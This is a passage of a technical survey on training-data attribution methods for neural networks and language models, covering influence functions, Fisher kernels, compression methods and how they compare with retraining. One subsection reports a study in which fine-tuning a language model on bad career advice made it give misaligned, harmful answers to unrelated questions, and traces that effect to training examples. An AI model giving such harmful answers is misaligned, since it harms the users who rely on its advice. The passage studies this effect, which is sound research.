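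The full gradient never has to be formed. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, compressing each side to 64 numbers gives a gradient with 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices together have 128,000 entries, whereas an ordinary projection to the same size would have 4.1 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. They can be random or consist of the top eigenvectors of K-FAC's $A$ and $S$.

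Choe and colleagues describe the matrix that LoGRA inverts as a projected Fisher information matrix or Hessian. But their code example collects statistics while backpropagating the ordinary training loss with the observed labels, so the matrix is a compressed empirical Fisher. LoRIF, which Li, Le and colleagues (2026) built on LoGRA, also uses a compressed empirical Fisher. They write the matrix as $\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed loss gradients of the training examples, and call it a Gauss-Newton approximation. With the observed labels, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is $n$ times the compressed $\hat F$.

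TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, also inverts a second-moment matrix of compressed gradients, one block at a time. According to *Under the Influence*, the matrix includes gradients from both the queries and the training examples. Including the query gradients shrinks directions that many queries share, such as those for a common phrasing. Since TrackStar scales gradients to length one, its score is a cosine.

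LoGRA, TrackStar and LoRIF are all compressed Fisher kernels in form, but they compute the matrix from observed labels. This matrix, $\hat F$, can be misleading even when computed exactly. Sampling labels from the model to build the matrix would fix this, but would require one extra backward pass per example.

LoRIF adds two further compressions. First, it arranges a layer's compressed gradient as a matrix and stores only a low-rank approximation. With rank 1, the 64-by-64 gradient takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Second, it keeps only the $r$ most important directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ of the training gradients, with strengths $\sigma_i^2$, and never builds the full matrix. The score can then be written as

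$$\frac1\lambda\Big[\phi(q)^\top\phi(z)-\sum_{i=1}^r\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,\big(v_i^\top\phi(q)\big)\big(v_i^\top\phi(z)\big)\Big].$$

The score is the dot product of the two gradients minus most of the dominant directions' contribution to it. If $r=0$, the score is just the dot product.

Reading from disk takes longer than the arithmetic. With 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of which went to loading gradients. Storing the gradients at rank 1 cut the total to 11 seconds, and the second compression cut it to 7. Li, Le and colleagues suggest using the savings to increase $k$, which improved attribution more than a higher rank did.

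Researchers also mix these techniques. *Under the Influence* fits K-FAC to compressed gradients, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* combines EK-FAC with low-rank projection.

### A closed form from single examples

*DataInf* works with the empirical Fisher of each layer but avoids inverting it by swapping two operations. It inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the results, instead of averaging first and then inverting:

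$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\Big).$$

Here $g_i$ stands for $g(z_i)$. The last expression needs only dot products between gradients, so the method never stores a matrix.

The drawback of this swap is that the score stays close to the gradient dot product unless the gradients are concentrated in a few directions. The eigenvalues of the matrix subtracted from $I$ add up to less than 1, so in a layer with a million weights, the correction averages less than one part in a million per direction.

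In the eight-point regression from earlier, with damping of 0.1, inverting $\hat F$ exactly gives the two points scores of 1.67 and 0.95, while swapping the operations gives 5.45 and 0.95. The first point actually matters about eleven times as much as the second. The error from swapping happens to help in this example because it moves the ratio of the scores towards the gradient dot product's ratio of ten to one, which is nearly right.

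### Damping as a dial

Let $e_1,\dots,e_p$ be the eigenvectors of $C$ and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_p$ its eigenvalues. The damped score is

$$g(q)^\top(C+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z)=\sum_i\frac{\big(e_i^\top g(q)\big)\big(e_i^\top g(z)\big)}{\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is far above every eigenvalue, all the denominators are about $\lambda$, so heavy damping turns any of these scores into a multiple of the gradient dot product. For example, if one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 0.001, the flat direction gets 1,000 times the weight of the steep one without damping, 11 times with $\lambda=0.1$, twice with $\lambda=1$, and about 1.1 times with $\lambda=10$.

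Choe and colleagues look at the same formula after whitening. They assume that gradient components tend to scale with the square root of the curvature, $\sqrt{\mu_i}$. Each direction then contributes in proportion to $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$, so directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ contribute very little. They use this to justify projection, which removes directions entirely rather than reducing their contribution. But Wang and colleagues found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good influence estimates, so removing them is not obviously safe.

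The matrix can also have no real effect even when every numerical check looks fine. Yao and colleagues estimated an empirical Fisher for 600 million parameters from 32 examples, so its rank was at most 32. Outside the span of those 32 gradients, its curvature is zero and the damped inverse only divides by $\lambda$. The gradients were also nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.002, so they showed no shared directions along which other examples' gradients might lie.

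The researchers compared the query's gradient before and after multiplying it by the damped inverse of the matrix. The cosine between the two was 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees, so the "influence" score was close to a plain gradient dot product. Doubling the number of examples increased the share of the gradient that the matrix covered by a factor of only 1.3.

No other check revealed this. The solver's relative error was about $10^{-6}$, and rankings from separate sets of 32 examples had a correlation of 0.993 because the damping dominated in both. Yao and colleagues switched to EK-FAC, whose estimate of curvature extends beyond the span of the sampled gradients. Their cosine takes little compute, and anyone using a damped score could check it. A value near 1 usually means that the matrix has little effect, although it could also mean that the true curvature is similar in all the directions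 that matter to the query.

### Sampling instead of inverting

One can avoid the matrix altogether by moving the parameters at random and watching which losses move together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of two examples as the covariance of their losses,

$$K(q,z)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta}\big[L(q,\theta),\,L(z,\theta)\big],$$

where the parameters $\theta$ come from a distribution concentrated near the trained ones. Its density is proportional to

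$$\exp\Big(-\beta\,n\,J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

The first term favours parameters with a low total training loss $nJ(\theta)$, and the second keeps them close to $\hat\theta$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each.

A short calculation connects this to influence functions. Write $\delta=\theta-\hat\theta$. At a minimum the gradient of $J$ is zero, so for small $\delta$ the exponent is a constant minus

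$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\beta nH+\gamma I)\,\delta.$$

That is a normal distribution with covariance matrix $(\beta nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. The loss on an example changes by about $\delta^\top g(z)$, so the covariance of two losses is

$$K(q,z)\approx g(q)^\top(\beta nH+\gamma I)^{-1}g(z)=\frac1{\beta n}\,g(q)^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{\beta n}I\Big)^{-1}g(z).$$

This is a damped influence score with $\lambda=\gamma/(\beta n)$. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, it is the predicted effect of removing $z$, including the factor $1/n$. If $H=F$, it is also the Fisher kernel in its random-shift interpretation.

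For the ten-email spam filter, we can compute the covariance exactly. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, it is 0.028 between two spam emails and −0.105 between a spam email and a non-spam email. These values equal the changes after refitting to three decimals, while the influence formula slightly underestimates those changes. The covariance uses the true shape of the loss rather than a quadratic approximation. One should not expect such close agreement in a network.

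In practice, the samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which is ordinary training on random batches with added noise and, here, a pull back towards $\hat\theta$. For each sample, we run every example through the network and record its loss, so we store one number per example per sample, regardless of the model's size. The method also works when $H$ has no inverse.

Sampling noise limits the precision of these estimates. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated examples is typically off by about 0.03, and successive samples from one chain are not independent. This is precise enough to find groups of related examples but probably not to rank millions of tiny influences. Adam and colleagues use the kernel to map how a network organises its data rather than to trace single predictions. In a small transformer trained on modular addition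 and division, the covariance was close to zero between problems of different types and often much larger between problems of the same type. The results also depend on $\gamma$, which acts as the damping.

### Cost and storage

The figures for EK-FAC and LoGRA come from a test by Choe and colleagues on Llama3-8B-Instruct with one A100 processor and a billion tokens of text. A "pair" is one query and one training sequence.

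| Method | Matrix inverted, with damping where used | What it stores | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Hessian or Gauss-Newton | A few vectors | Often thousands of iterations per query |
| ASTRA | Gauss-Newton | EK-FAC factors | Hundreds of iterations per query |
| EK-FAC | Fisher, approximated layer by layer | 89 GB | 12.2 pairs per second |
| TRAK | Unweighted Gauss-Newton, compressed | Compressed gradients for each trained model | Ran out of memory (80 GB) on models with over a billion parameters |
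| LoGRA | Empirical Fisher, compressed | 3.5 TB | 79,004 pairs per second |
| TrackStar | Second moment of training and query gradients, compressed | Compressed gradients of all candidates | Grows linearly with model and dataset size |
| LoRIF | Empirical Fisher, compressed and low-rank | 2.3 to 20 times less than LoGRA | 1.3 to 20 times faster than LoGRA |
| Loss kernel | None (implicitly the Hessian) | One loss per example per sample | Three hours on four A100s for 10,000 images |

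At these speeds, EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours to score 256 queries against the billion tokens. LoGRA would take about 59 hours to compute and store the compressed gradients, then under two hours to score the queries. Disk space is cheap compared with GPU time, since Choe and colleagues put a terabyte at about 3 cents an hour and an A100 at about 4 dollars.

LoGRA's almost 6,500-fold advantage in scoring speed is partly due to the setup. EK-FAC handled queries in batches of four and recomputed every training gradient for each batch, which took about 177 hours each time. If all 256 queries shared one pass, as the rank-32 compression of Grosse and colleagues allows, the total might fall to a few hundred hours. LoGRA would still need several times less compute time, and it could reuse its stored gradients for the next set of queries.

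## Which scores best predict what retraining would show?

The best score depends on the kind of retraining. When small networks retrain from scratch on part of their data, influence scores predict the results better the more closely their matrix matches the Hessian. When a finished model trains for only a few more steps, the plain gradient dot product often does best. Retraining results are harder to predict for language models. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect.

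### One retraining run is mostly noise

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model from a distribution, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Attribution then means predicting how removing training data would change that distribution.

Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of a query's loss across training runs. Suppose the removal shifts the average loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. Reducing the standard error of the difference to the size of that shift would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. The difference between two single runs is therefore almost entirely due to chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out effect is noisy rather than broken, and that a low correlation with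 single retraining runs is weak evidence against an attribution method.

The linear datamodeling score reduces the noise by removing much more data, often half of it. But Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation behind influence functions rose sharply as they removed more examples, so the score tests influence functions where their derivation is least reliable.

It also compares only averages. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more with each other. A ranking by average effect would miss the second training point.

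### A response that stays near the trained model

Noise explains only part of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence derivation starts from the trained ones.
- Damping penalises moving away from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
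- If training stopped early, retraining also continues to learn from all the other examples.
- The derivation replaces the response to a removal with a straight line.
- The solver only approximates the inverse.

They measured all five parts of the gap in models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. In logistic regression, every part was small. In the networks, the first three accounted for most of the gap, and the other two were usually at least ten times smaller. More weight decay shrank every part, and wider networks had a smaller linearisation error.

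The first three parts are differences in what one is estimating. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. Removing $z$ then leads to the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

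$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training input $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The objective therefore favors a model that does worse on $z$ but keeps its other predictions and its weights close to the trained model's.

For a softmax classifier, $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new class probabilities. Its average over the training inputs is about $\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$ for a small step $\delta$, so to first order the solution is

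$$\delta=\frac1n(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g(z).$$

Multiplying by the query's gradient gives the damped Fisher-kernel score, up to the factor $1/n$. The remainder $R$, which is the difference between $H$ and $F$ in a network, does not appear because each $D_i$ has zero slope at $\theta^s$. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Gauss-Newton matrix here is the exact matrix for a different response, rather than an approximation to the Hessian.

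To see the difference this makes, suppose we stop training the spam filter at $\theta=0$, where it gives every email a spam probability of 0.5, even though eight of its ten training emails are spam. The table gives the change in $\theta$ from that point, without damping.

| Email removed | Influence formula | PBRF | Training to the end without the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.20 | −0.22 | +1.25 |
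| Not spam | +0.20 | +0.22 | +2.08 |

Removing a spam email should make the filter less likely to predict spam, and the first two columns show this. In the last column, $\theta$ rises in both cases because the filter had not yet learned that most emails are spam.

Bae and colleagues then compared influence scores with three kinds of measured effect in networks trained on handwritten digits. The numbers are Spearman correlations.

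| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Only 20 random examples were removed for each network, so a meaningless ranking would often have a correlation of 0.2 or -0.2. The correlations with the PBRF are clearly distinguishable from zero, but those with retraining from scratch are not.

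*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) objects that the PBRF is a non-standard objective tailored to be close to influence functions. The objection is fair, because nobody trains a model by penalising changes in its predictions, although the high correlations do confirm that the linear approximation and the solver work well. Bae and colleagues argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need the exact effect of retraining. That seems right for debugging, but it does not help someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without certain data.

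### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect influence functions to real training in another way. Instead of assuming that training finds the one best set of parameters, they differentiate through the training run itself, a technique called *unrolled differentiation*. Let $r_t$ be the predicted change in the parameters at step $t$ if $z$ had been missing throughout. For gradient descent on the full dataset with learning rate $\eta$,

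$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac\eta n\,g_t(z),$$

where $H_t$ and $g_t(z)$ are the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ at that step. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps. The second adds the push from $z$ that this step no longer receives.

If the parameters settle at a minimum, $r_t$ stops changing once $H r=\frac1n g(z)$, which means

$$r=\frac1n H^{-1}g(z).$$

This is the influence function's prediction. The argument requires the loss to have positive curvature at the trained parameters, but the loss can have any number of other minima.

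The theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues covers training on random batches with a shrinking learning rate, and it allows directions in which the loss is completely flat. It requires, among other conditions, that the gradient of $z$ has no component in those directions. The unrolled response then converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions, which depends on the path training took. If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction, we should expect the response to diverge.

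In a test of this result on a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions had a correlation of about 90% late in training. The queries' gradients had almost no component along the flat directions, so the part that influence functions leave out hardly affected the predictions.

A second theorem models the trained parameters as a sample from a distribution concentrated on the lowest points of the loss. Shifting each model by its own influence function is the best small adjustment for turning samples from this distribution into samples from the one without $z$. "Best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution, in the limit where the distribution is fully concentrated. Influence functions can therefore predict how a population of retrained models would change even if they cannot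 predict any single run.

### Short training favours the dot product

The same recursion also describes models that train only briefly. If the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ stay roughly constant, then starting from $r_0=0$ gives

$$r_k=\frac1n\big[I-(I-\eta H)^k\big]H^{-1}g(z)$$

after $k$ steps. A direction with curvature $c$ therefore has weight $\big(1-(1-\eta c)^k\big)/c$. After one step the weight is $\eta$ in every direction, so the gradient dot product gives the right ranking. After very many steps it is $1/c$, as in the influence score.

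With a learning rate of 0.1, a flat direction of curvature 0.001 has the same weight as a steep direction of curvature 1 after one step, 1.5 times the weight after 10 steps, 10 times after 100 and 632 times after 10,000. The ratio approaches 1,000 with more steps. Stopping early works much like damping with $\lambda$ around $1/(\eta k)$. For 100 steps that is $\lambda=0.1$, which gave a similar ratio of 11 in the earlier damping example.

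Wei and colleagues tested this range directly. People who download a finished model cannot rerun its training, so they measured how sensitive the model is to an example during further training. They continued training without one example, averaged the results over 100 random seeds, and subtracted the average change over all the removals, because further training would have caused much of that change anyway. In the spam filter that stopped at $\theta=0$, further training on all ten emails raises $\theta$ by 1.39. Subtracting 1.39 from the change after each removal leaves −0.13 for a spam email and +0.69 for a non-spam email, which have the expected signs.

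The experiments used four datasets of numerical features, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. For each query, they compared the predicted and measured effects of removing 50 or 100 training examples, using cosine similarity.

The gradient dot product had some of the highest similarities of any method at first, but they declined with further training. The gradient cosine was generally worse, which makes sense because the length of a gradient is part of the effect. DataInf behaved almost exactly like the dot product, as its formula suggests, and the cosine similarity between the two was typically above 0.95.

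Conjugate gradient and LiSSA, both applied to the Gauss-Newton matrix, did not get worse with more training and sometimes improved, but they never reached the dot product's peak. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three. TRAK did badly when it used one trained model instead of several.

The decline of the dot product fits the formula for $r_k$, but the lower maximum of the influence methods does not, since they should eventually catch up. Perhaps Wei and colleagues did not train for long enough, or perhaps by the time flat directions matter, the network has moved too far for a matrix computed at the starting point to describe it. Every method had a much lower similarity on the photographs and the sentences, and the researchers concede that the scores may not resemble the measured effects there at all.

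### Which approximations lose accuracy

Hong and colleagues made the most careful comparison of scores with retraining from scratch. They trained small multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used the 179 test images as queries. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half, 5,000 in total, so that averaging would remove most of the randomness.

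They then computed influence scores with five matrices, the exact Hessian and four approximations to it. Because the networks are softmax classifiers, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix $F$, so replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton turns an influence score into a Fisher-kernel score. Accuracy mostly fell with each further approximation. The Hessian did slightly better than Gauss-Newton, followed by Gauss-Newton without coupling between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

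The next table shows how much each approximation step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total drop in the linear datamodeling score. A negative number means the step slightly improved the score.

| Network | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Dropping coupling between layers | Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | Using K-FAC's eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% |
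| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |

Hong and colleagues describe the 72% as a drop in percentage points, but the figures in each row add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of the total loss. A large share can therefore represent a small absolute loss, especially at 1,000 epochs, where all five methods had similar scores.

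Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix makes the scores less accurate, mainly early in training. At 10 epochs the network still makes many errors, and these errors enter the remainder $R$. As training continued, $R$ shrank relative to the Hessian and accounted for a smaller share of the lost accuracy. For a small network that has trained for a long time, the Hessian and Fisher scores predict the results of retraining almost equally well.

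The abstract attributes most of the loss to K-FAC's eigenvalues, its estimates of the curvature in each direction. This explanation fits the error in the matrix better than it fits the drop in attribution accuracy. Across eight settings, including three with wider networks, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused more than half of the matrix error in five. But it never caused more than half of the drop in the linear datamodeling score, and it was the largest single cause of that drop in only two settings.

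Dropping the coupling between layers had a larger effect than expected from its small matrix error, and it caused the largest share of the loss at 1,000 epochs. ASTRA, the iterative method that starts from EK-FAC, restores this coupling. Hong and colleagues cite results in which ASTRA attributed predictions more accurately than EK-FAC across several kinds of network.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that LiSSA did consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The difference may come from the solver. Hong and colleagues decomposed each matrix exactly and inverted every eigenvalue with an absolute value above 0.0001, including negative ones. LiSSA cannot invert the negative ones, because its series grows without limit in any direction where the damped curvature is negative. The Hessian may therefore contain useful information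 that LiSSA cannot extract.

Leaving out damping probably also made K-FAC look worse, because the inverse magnifies errors in small eigenvalues and damping would hide many of those errors. Hong and colleagues did not test other cut-offs or any damping, and their networks have at most about 10,000 parameters, so the exact shares are unlikely to carry over to large models. They also did not test the empirical Fisher $\hat F$, which many methods for large models use.

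### Fine-tuned language models

Researchers can retrain a small language model hundreds of times if each run only fine-tunes it. *Bergson* fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of that text, and predicted the loss on 50 queries.

| Method | Information used | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 |
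| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model | 0.184 |

MAGIC performs unrolled differentiation exactly, while SOURCE approximates it by dividing training into a few segments and treating the Hessian and the gradients as constant within each. MAGIC's predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.979 with the measured losses, which accounts for 96% of the variation between retrained models, compared with 0.295 and 9% for EK-FAC.

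So the effects of training data on this model are predictable, and most of EK-FAC's error comes from using only the final model and an approximate matrix. But MAGIC has to repeat its pass through the training run for each query, and it needs access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have.

EK-FAC's lead over TrackStar is statistically clear, since each score's margin of error is only about 0.015. But this lead does not show that $F$ is better than $\hat F$. TrackStar uses the empirical Fisher, and in this test it also compressed each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients. Any of the differences between the methods could explain the gap.

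Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how removing training examples changed a model's behaviour rather than its loss. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then used various scores to choose a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained 12 times for each choice.

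Removing the most influential fifth of training examples according to EK-FAC lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing random examples made almost no difference. The gradient cosine, computed from compressed gradients, did nearly as well as EK-FAC on this dataset and two others. *Under the Influence* cites earlier work on emergent misalignment by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) for the same pattern, in which gradients without any matrix often match EK-FAC.

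The short training may be part of the reason. The model saw each example once, in batches of 16, for about 370 steps. By the formula for $r_k$, the flattest directions gain little extra weight in so few steps, so a score that ignores curvature loses less accuracy. This is only a rough argument, because the researchers used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients.

The scores were also predictive in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues ordered the data by predicted influence and trained separate models on each tenth, the misalignment rate mostly rose with predicted influence. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

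WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without looking at the model being trained, almost perfectly separated good from bad advice in a dataset with half of each. Its area under the curve was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing examples by EK-FAC score changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them by WildGuard score. Measuring how well a score recovers labels is therefore a poor substitute for testing it by retraining, even when the labels clearly matter.

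### Retraining GPT-2 without a property

Fine-tuning adds a little to what a model has already learned. The best evidence on training from scratch comes from *Under the Influence*, which trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. It removed every sentence it could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. It then checked how often the ten highest-scoring training sentences for such a query had the property.

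Four of the properties were grammatical:

- quantifiers after "there", where "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "herself"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?"
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation

The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To isolate the property, the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

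K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and gradients without a matrix were consistently the weakest. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. The best precision at 10 was 86% for "there", up to 51% for question order and negation, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, it was at most 35% with the model trained on a general corpus and 26% with the one trained on Wikipedia.

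BM25, the keyword search, found reflexives perfectly because "himself" is a distinctive word and the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in that word. It matched the best attribution method on question order and did worse on everything else. Contrasting correct and incorrect sentences hurt BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" as a keyword, so any sentence about France scores well.

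The attribution figures are low partly because a sentence counts as a hit only if it contains the grammatical property being tested. Many of K-FAC's misses for reflexives were sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee", where a pronoun refers back to the subject. A model could plausibly learn something about "himself" from these. In concurrent work that *Under the Influence* cites, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that did *not* contain the grammatical property, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. So at least some of these apparent misses do affect the model.

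For facts, a sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both, and 66% mentioned just one. Removing the sentences that support a fact often did not stop the model from predicting it. Accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell by less than 4 percentage points.

Some of the percentages rest on few queries. With 5.6 billion tokens, the full model got 98.1% of the 1,000 "there" pairs right, and the model without such sentences still got 91.3%. The figure of 86% therefore comes from fewer than 90 pairs. There were 52 queries for facts in the general corpus. Some properties are also more common than others, so randomly chosen sentences would score higher on them. The researchers used one architecture and one seed per model, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

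Their appendix also compares K-FAC with EK-FAC. With damping of 0.1 and the same treatment of gradients, mean precision was 55.9% for K-FAC and 56.1% for EK-FAC, and their rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction therefore made almost no difference here, although it mattered in the digit networks of Hong and colleagues. The damping could explain this. The test could too, because the top ten sentences may all have the property even if their order is wrong.

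### Normalisation and the choice of query

All three attribution methods in *Under the Influence* divide each gradient by its length. This keeps long gradients from dominating, but it also discards information about the size of an effect. In the eight-point regression from earlier, the points with targets $+1$ and $+0.1$ have influence scores of 2 and 0.2. After dividing by the length of each rescaled gradient, both scores are 1.41, even though the first point matters eleven times as much as the second.

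Normalisation can also rank the wrong sentences highly. Of the top ten sentences for facts, 22% had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to dividing by length, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text. A method can therefore retrieve relevant passages well with normalised scores but predict the size of retraining effects badly, or the reverse.

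Methods also disagree because researchers choose different queries. A gradient for the correct sentence alone reflects everything that makes the sentence more likely, including its topic and common words. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results to contrasting it with an incorrect one for "there", question order and facts, but was not enough to find the property for reflexives and negation. Outside such experiments, people seldom have a matching incorrect sentence whose gradient they can subtract.

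Paulo and colleagues addressed this by sampling ten answers to each question and weighting each answer's gradient by a judge model's rating. Features common to good and bad answers, such as being written in English, then mostly cancel. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a test example with a measure of the concept of interest. According to *Under the Influence*, they found that the usual loss retrieves examples related to generic concepts in the query, while the concept-based measure finds examples of the specific trait more directly. A better matrix would not fix this problem, because the query's gradient already points in the wrong direction before the inverse matrix is applied.
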